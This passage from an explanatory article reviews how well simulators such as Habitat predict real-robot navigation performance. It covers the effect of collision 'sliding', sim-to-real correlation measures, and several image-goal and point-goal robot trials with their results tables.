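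Collisions per episode and separate contacts can change in opposite directions. With sliding off, the guard cut ETPNav's collisions per episode from 21.1 to 3.0, but separate contacts rose slightly, from 2.15 to 2.51, because the guard broke long periods of pushing into several short touches. Pham and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both numbers, along with the sliding setting and the share of successes that include contact.

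They have not tried the guard on a physical robot. It needs depth images from all around the robot and a position estimate accurate enough to recognise a spot to within 1 cm. Habitat provides both exactly, but a real robot's position estimate drifts as it moves, so the guard could fail to recognise spots where the robot had been blocked.

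## What happens on real robots

Kadian and colleagues found the sliding problem by running the same point-goal agents on a physical robot and in a simulated copy of the room. Scores in Habitat poorly predicted scores on the robot until the researchers turned sliding off in the simulated tests. The experiment doesn't show that agents trained with sliding fail on robots. Later robot trials have produced both high and low success rates for agents trained in simulation, mostly for reasons other than sliding.

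### Nine agents in a room and its copy

Kadian and colleagues tested nine agents on a LoCoBot in a 6.5 by 10 m room, where they arranged tall cardboard boxes in three layouts of increasing difficulty. They scanned each layout with a 3D camera, which took about ten minutes, and loaded the scans into Habitat. Each agent made five trips per layout, repeating each trip three times on the robot and three times in simulation, for a total of 810 runs. The 405 robot runs took about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours in total.

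An agent succeeded if it stopped within 0.2 m of the goal after at most 200 steps and 40 collisions. A laser scanner measured the robot's position to within about 7 cm, so the agents always had a good estimate of where the goal was.

To measure how well simulation predicted the robot results, the researchers introduced the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). It is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the agents' scores in the two settings:

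SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

Here sᵢ is the score of agent i in simulation, rᵢ is its score on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all agents. An SRCC of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they show no linear relationship. If every agent scored exactly 20 points lower on the robot, the SRCC would still be 1, and a researcher could use the simulator to pick the best agent.

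The nine agents differed in what they could see and in how they had trained. Some had a depth camera and some a colour camera, while others used depth that a separate network had estimated from colour images. Their SPL scores were:

| Sensor | Sliding in training | Motion noise in training | Robot | Copy, sliding on | Copy, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Off | Half | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
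| Depth | Off | Full | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Estimated depth | Off | Half | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Estimated depth | Off | Full | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Colour | Off | Half | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Colour | Off | Full | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Depth | On | None | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Estimated depth | On | None | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Colour | On | None | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

With sliding on in the simulated tests, the SRCC was 0.603 for SPL and 0.18 for success. Turning sliding off raised these figures to 0.875 and 0.844. Of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents, the number that simulation ranked in the wrong order by SPL fell from nine to five.

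The correlation for success was very low because, with sliding on, nearly every agent succeeded almost every time in the copy. That left hardly any variation to correlate with the robot results, which varied widely. SPL was more informative because it still separated direct routes from indirect ones. Sliding also made the agents look better than they were. Their average SPL was 0.67 in the copy with sliding, compared with 0.57 on the robot. Without sliding it was 0.52, so the strict simulator slightly underestimated them.

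Nine agents are a small sample. If they were a random selection of possible agents, the 95% confidence interval for the success figure would run from −0.55 to 0.75 with sliding on and from 0.41 to 0.97 with it off. The comparison between the two settings is more reliable than the overlap between these intervals suggests, because both figures use the same robot runs.

The researchers also chose the simulator settings using the same trials on which they reported the improvement. They tested eleven levels of motion noise, each with sliding on and off, and kept the combination with the highest SRCC. New agents in a new building would probably give a lower figure. But the chosen combination had no noise, like the original setting, so the whole improvement came from turning sliding off.

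The copy also had to be accurate. When the researchers deleted 5% of the surface triangles from the scans, the SRCC fell by 23%.

### Testing with sliding and training with it

The SRCC results show that a simulated test with sliding can mislead researchers about which agents will do well on a robot, regardless of how those agents were trained. The results from the nine agents don't make clear whether training with sliding makes an agent worse on a robot.

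The three agents trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.61 on the robot, compared with 0.55 for the six trained without it, even though Kadian and colleagues warned that agents that exploit sliding fail badly on real robots. The advantage comes from the agents that used a colour camera. Among these, the one trained with sliding scored 0.61, and the two trained without it averaged 0.39. Among the agents that used depth or estimated depth, those trained without sliding were ahead by about 0.02. The best agent on the robot was also trained without sliding.

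Motion noise makes these comparisons unreliable. All six agents trained without sliding had noise added to their movements during training, while the three trained with sliding did not. The noise model was based on measurements of the robot's movements, but the researchers suspected it did not match the conditions in their room. A poor noise model could have worsened the performance of the agents trained without sliding, and a good one could have improved it enough to hide some harm from training without sliding. Separating the effects of noise and sliding would require agents that differ only in the sliding setting.

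The room may also have been too easy to reveal the problem. In simulated Gibson homes, the agents trained with sliding lost 44% of their SPL when the researchers switched sliding off, and the others lost 28%. In the copy of the laboratory, the losses were closer, at 26% and 21%. Large boxes in an open room are easy to see and leave an agent few places to get stuck. Homes have thin chair and table legs, doorways, and narrow gaps between furniture, so an agent that depends on sliding would probably lose more performance there than it did among the boxes.

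### Early image-goal trials

Point-goal robots are given the goal's location, so these trials could not test whether an agent finds its way by comparing images. *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations* (Silwal, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) tested image-goal agents on a Stretch, a slim wheeled robot with an arm. The agents trained by reinforcement learning for 600 million steps in 800 scanned HM3D buildings, then attempted ten episodes in an unfamiliar apartment. The researchers narrowed the simulated camera's field of view to 42° to match the robot's.

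Five agents used existing visual encoders, pre-trained on large collections of images or video and kept frozen. A sixth started from random weights and learned to see from navigation reward, with random changes to its images in training:

| Visual encoder | Success, simulation | Success, robot | Collisions per episode, simulation | Collisions per episode, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 34.7% | 10% | 11.2 | 3.0 |
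| R3M | 25.0% | 20% | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| CLIP | 39.0% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| MVP | 60.3% | 50% | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| VC-1 Base | 61.0% | 60% | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| VC-1 Large | 60.0% | 90% | 3.9 | 1.0 |

The agent with the VC-1 Large encoder reached nine of its ten goals, while the agent whose vision was trained only from reward reached one. Even with ten episodes each, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The agents were only 25 points apart in simulation, so the simulated test greatly understated the value of pre-training.

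The agent trained from random weights also collided most in both settings. Every agent collided less often on the robot, partly because a serious collision ended the episode. Real trials can therefore be harsher than Habitat with sliding disabled, where an agent can hit a wall, turn and carry on.

Across these six agents, the correlation between simulated and real success is about 0.84. This mostly reflects the difference between three weak encoders and three strong ones, so it doesn't confirm that simulation predicts robot performance well. Silwal and colleagues also tested eight variants of the two VC-1 agents. The variants differed in size, in whether navigation training changed the encoder, and in whether the training images had random changes. Across all eight, the correlation is about −0.33. Two variants with 75% success in simulation reached 60% and 10% on the robot, while one with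 47% in simulation reached 90%.

Some of this disagreement is noise. If an agent succeeds in six episodes out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. The paper also gives two simulated scores, 61% and 75%, for what appears to be the same VC-1 Base agent. Simulation could identify the better encoders in this study, but it would have been a mistake to choose between good agents because their simulated scores differed by a few percentage points. The paper's headline correlation of about 0.9 does not contradict this, because it comes from robot arms trained on real demonstrations.

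In *Navigating to Objects Specified by Images*, Krantz, Gervet and colleagues (2023) assembled a system from existing parts instead of training a navigation policy. The system builds a map from depth images and explores the nearest unknown area. At every step, it also looks for matching points in the current view and the goal photograph. Once the combined confidence of the matches passes a threshold, it marks the object on its map and plans a path there.

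On a Stretch robot, this system reached the right object in seven of eight episodes in an office and an apartment. The goal photographs came from a mobile phone, so the system did not need the matched cameras of the standard image-goal task. The shortest route to each object was between 3 and 10 m, and the object was never visible from the start. In simulation, the system succeeded in 56% of episodes, compared with 25% for the best agent trained to map images to actions, but the researchers did not run that agent on the robot.

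The planner in such a system cannot learn to slide, because it never learns from reward. It can still get stuck if its map is wrong. Of 100 sampled failures in simulation, the researchers attributed 64 to errors in recognising the goal and 11 to local navigation, so image comparison was again the greater weakness.

### Images that misled a trained agent

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compared a system built from separate modules with an agent trained to map images to actions. The task was to find a named kind of object, such as a bed or a toilet. Each system attempted 60 episodes across six real homes, for a total of 45 hours of robot time.

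The modular system, which combined a map with a learned strategy for choosing where to search, succeeded in 90% of episodes on real robots and 81% in simulation. A classical version that always explored the nearest unknown area succeeded in 80% on real robots and 78% in simulation. The agent trained to turn images into actions succeeded in only 23% on real robots.

The paper describes this last result as a fall from 77%, but the 77% belongs to a different version of the agent. The researchers trained four versions and ran each of them for ten episodes in one home:

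| Camera in training | Object-recognition network trained on | Learning method | Success, simulation | Success, real home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's | Simulated images | Imitation, then reward | 77% | 0% |
| Robot's | Simulated images | Imitation, then reward | 71% | 0% |
| Robot's | Real images | Imitation, then reward | 61% | 10% |
| Robot's | Real images | Imitation only | 48% | 30% |

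They tested the last version in all six homes, so the like-for-like fall was from 48% to 23%. That is still a loss of about half, but it is much smaller than the fall the paper emphasises.

The four agents ranked in roughly the reverse order on the robot compared with simulation. Each change that made the agent better suited to the simulator appeared to make it worse in the home. For example, training by reward raised simulated success from 48% to 61%, but the agent completed one real episode instead of three. A difference of two episodes could easily be chance, so this is only a hint that the agent had learned something specific to the simulator from reward training.

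The evidence about images is stronger. When Gervet and colleagues tested an object-recognition network trained on simulated images on real ones, its accuracy score fell from 0.45 to 0.10. A network trained on real images lost much less when tested on simulated ones, falling from 0.50 to 0.35. An agent that navigates from misread images can make a new mistake at every step, whereas the modular system used a recognition network trained on real photographs and made its decisions from a simple map.

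The agent also hit things far more often than the modular and classical systems did. According to the researchers' log, it exceeded the limit of 20 collisions per episode in 18 of its 60 episodes, while the other two systems did so in two each. The agent may have failed to recognise obstacles in real images, or recognised them and steered badly. The experiment did not separate these causes or vary whether sliding was allowed in training.

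Obstacles were sometimes harder to deal with in simulation than in reality. About 5.5% of the modular system's simulated episodes failed because flaws in the navigation mesh created narrow passages where its planner got stuck. A strict collision rule in a badly scanned building can therefore penalise an agent for hitting obstacles that do not exist in the real building, which may be one reason some systems do better on a robot than in simulation.

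Gervet and colleagues trained without motion noise because, they wrote, Kadian and colleagues had found that it hurt real-world performance. But that study found that noise in the simulated test made the test less predictive of real-world performance. In the same study, agents trained with full noise did better on the robot than those trained with half noise, for all three sensors. As with sliding, it is easy to confuse a setting's effect on the test with its effect on what an agent learns.

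### How much of a robot's motion to simulate

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking Sim2Real* that point-goal agents did worse when trained with detailed physics, even though unrealistic collisions can mislead agents. They trained agents for walking robots in two ways. In the simple version, the simulator moved the whole robot to its next position once per second, and left it where it was if the move would cause a collision. In the detailed version, the simulator calculated the forces in the robot's legs 240 times per second.

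The researchers then tested the agents on Spot, a four-legged robot, in a furnished office lobby. The agent with simple training completed all five episodes, which averaged 10 m. Agents with detailed training completed between one and three. The researchers left Spot's safety system on to avoid damage. It prevented the robot from coming within 10 cm of an obstacle, so the trial did not test what happens after real contact.

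Truong and colleagues give two reasons for the result. The simple simulator ran so much faster that its agents gathered ten times as much experience in less than half the time. The agents trained with detailed physics had also adapted to the errors of one particular simulation. In one case, an agent's success rate fell from 49.8% to 22.3% when it moved to another simulator, even though both used the same physics engine.

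Detailed physics can therefore contain shortcuts too. The simple simulator handled collisions much as Habitat does with sliding off, and that was enough for a robot to navigate around furniture, at least in five episodes. This suggests a simulator can train a useful agent without realistic friction and bouncing, as long as walking into an obstacle doesn't move the agent forward.

The simple version leaves out important factors, such as how quickly a robot speeds up and how closely it follows a command. Truong and colleagues recommend adding these with a small model based on measurements of the real robot. Janny and colleagues had similarly trained their agent with realistic acceleration and braking. *EIDA* (2026) reports that learning how the target robot responds to commands, and using those responses in training, helped in tests on a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot.

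### Image-goal robots in 2026

More recent image-goal robots differ from the agents in the sliding experiments in almost every part of their training. The system in *RoamFlow* first imitates planned routes that avoid obstacles and then learns from a reward that deducts 0.1 for each collision. It also has a depth camera, and it proposes several short paths and chooses the one that looks safest. The researchers compared five systems on a Unitree Go2, with 20 runs each across three real settings:

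| System | Success, simulated Gibson homes | Success, robot | Collisions per run, robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoMaD, faster version | 38.4% | 70% | 0.70 |
| NoMaD | 43.1% | 75% | 0.50 |
| FlowNav, faster version | 47.5% | 80% | 0.35 |
| FlowNav | 50.7% | 90% | 0.25 |
| *RoamFlow* | 68.7% | 100% | 0.10 |

The five systems rank in the same order in simulation and on the robot, and those with higher success also collided less. The match is inexact, because NoMaD had depth images on the robot but not in simulation, and a five-point difference on the robot amounts to one run. All five systems succeeded much more often on the robot, probably because the three real settings were easier than the simulated homes. The systems had a ready-made map of linked locations, so they did not have to explore an unknown building.

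In simulation, reward training raised this system's success rate from 51.3% to 68.7% and reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 25.9% to 10.9%. Reward can teach an agent to avoid walls when collisions are penalized. The version without reward training was not tested on the robot, so the experiment can't show how much of this improvement carried over.

Nascivera and colleagues' drone agent, which compares images using frozen pre-trained features, performed about as well in reality as in simulation. It reached 84% of goals in 25 real flights and 82.3% in 1,000 simulated ones. A flight succeeded only if the drone came within 0.15 m of the goal camera's position and 10° of its orientation while almost stationary. This is far stricter than the usual image-goal rule. Successful real flights ended an average of 0.118 m from the goal, even though the control system lost about 31% of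 the video frames.

Simulation and reality may still differ despite the close agreement. With 25 flights, the true success rate could plausibly lie between 65% and 94%. The real flights also began an average of 3 m from the goal, whereas a third of the simulated ones covered 5 to 10 m. And the goal photograph always overlapped with the drone's first view, so the drone never had to search for the right room.

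The training simulator modelled the drone's motors, battery, air resistance and delays, and varied many of these properties at random so that the agent could not rely on exact values. Touching a wall counted as a crash, and the penalty for a failed flight was 20 points, twice the bonus for success.

However, the researchers found that collisions interfered with learning while the agent was imitating its teacher, so they turned collision detection off for that stage and back on when the agent began learning from reward. This resembles training with sliding first and then without it. In both cases, lenient contact rules helped an agent early on, but the drone then trained for a long time under the strict rule before it flew in a real room.

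### Measuring whether simulators rank agents correctly

Robot-arm researchers have recently applied the logic of the SRCC to whole simulators. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using five policies that turn images and written instructions into movements. The comparison used 1,115 attempts by a real robot and 11,800 in simulation.

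The main measure was Spearman correlation, which compares only how the simulator and the robot rank the policies. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, and with five policies, swapping two neighbours reduces it to 0.9. The three simulators' average scores across several kinds of change to the tasks were 0.40, 0.575 and 0.70. A developer who used the lowest-scoring simulator to choose a policy would often have picked the wrong one.

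The paper argues that a good simulator should also make policies fail for the same reasons they fail on a real robot. In the real tests, unfamiliar objects caused the largest drop in performance, followed by changes in object positions. Only the simulator with the best rankings reproduced that order. By this standard, Habitat with sliding on is a poor test of navigation, because it removes one of the main ways a real robot fails, which is getting stuck against an obstacle.

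The researchers then trained all five policies a little more in the best simulator and tested them there again. The average rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875. They suggest that the extra training removes differences in how well each policy copes with the simulator's appearance, although too much of it can hide real differences between policies. Like Kadian and colleagues, they measured the improvement against the same robot results they had used to choose the simulator, so a new set of policies would be a better test.

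High rank correlations can also hide important errors. *Planner–Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (Saeed, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 runs of a small self-driving car on a real track and 30 in a simulated copy. The car used one of two route planners with one of three steering controllers, rather than a learned agent.

The simulated and real rankings for steering accuracy and smoothness agreed well, with Spearman correlations between 0.77 and 0.94. But the effect of the route planner almost disappeared in simulation. Changing the planner altered a measure of jerky steering by at most 0.030 in simulation and by 0.141 to 0.843 on the real car. The simulated car always drove at exactly the commanded speed, while the real one drove faster, by an amount that depended on the planner. This simplification hid the planner's effect, much as sliding hid differences in success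 among Kadian and colleagues' agents.

Gervet and colleagues used SRCC differently, to mean the correlation between one agent's success or failure in each simulated episode and in the same episode in reality. Their modular system scored only 0.70 because it failed in different episodes in the two settings, although its overall success rate was almost the same. Their figures are therefore not comparable with the 0.844 for nine agents, and an SRCC is hard to interpret unless the paper states what was correlated.

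### A robot trial that would isolate sliding

The image-goal trials by Silwal and colleagues, by Nascivera and colleagues, and in *RoamFlow* did not compare agents trained with and without sliding. A robot trial could compare three versions of the channel-stacking agent that Monaci and colleagues tested in Habitat with sliding off. The version trained without sliding succeeded in 31.7% of episodes, the one trained with sliding in 54.6%, and the one trained with sliding and then fine-tuned in 65.7%. If they ranked the same way on a robot, training with sliding would be useful despite the bad habits it creates.

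The trial would need more episodes than most robot studies have run. Each agent would need about 70 episodes to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 31.7% and 54.6%, at the usual 5% significance level. At six minutes per episode, that is about seven hours of robot time per agent. Confirming the smaller benefit of fine-tuning would take about 300 episodes per agent. Running all the agents on the same routes could reduce these numbers somewhat, but image-goal episodes in a whole home could take much longer than six minutes.

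The result would also depend on what the robot does when it touches something. If a serious collision ends the episode, as in Silwal and colleagues' tests, an agent trained with sliding might fail at the first door frame. If the robot only stops, as it did for Kadian and colleagues, the agent can still turn away and reach the goal. Researchers would therefore need to record every contact and what the robot did next, and ideally test the agents under both rules.
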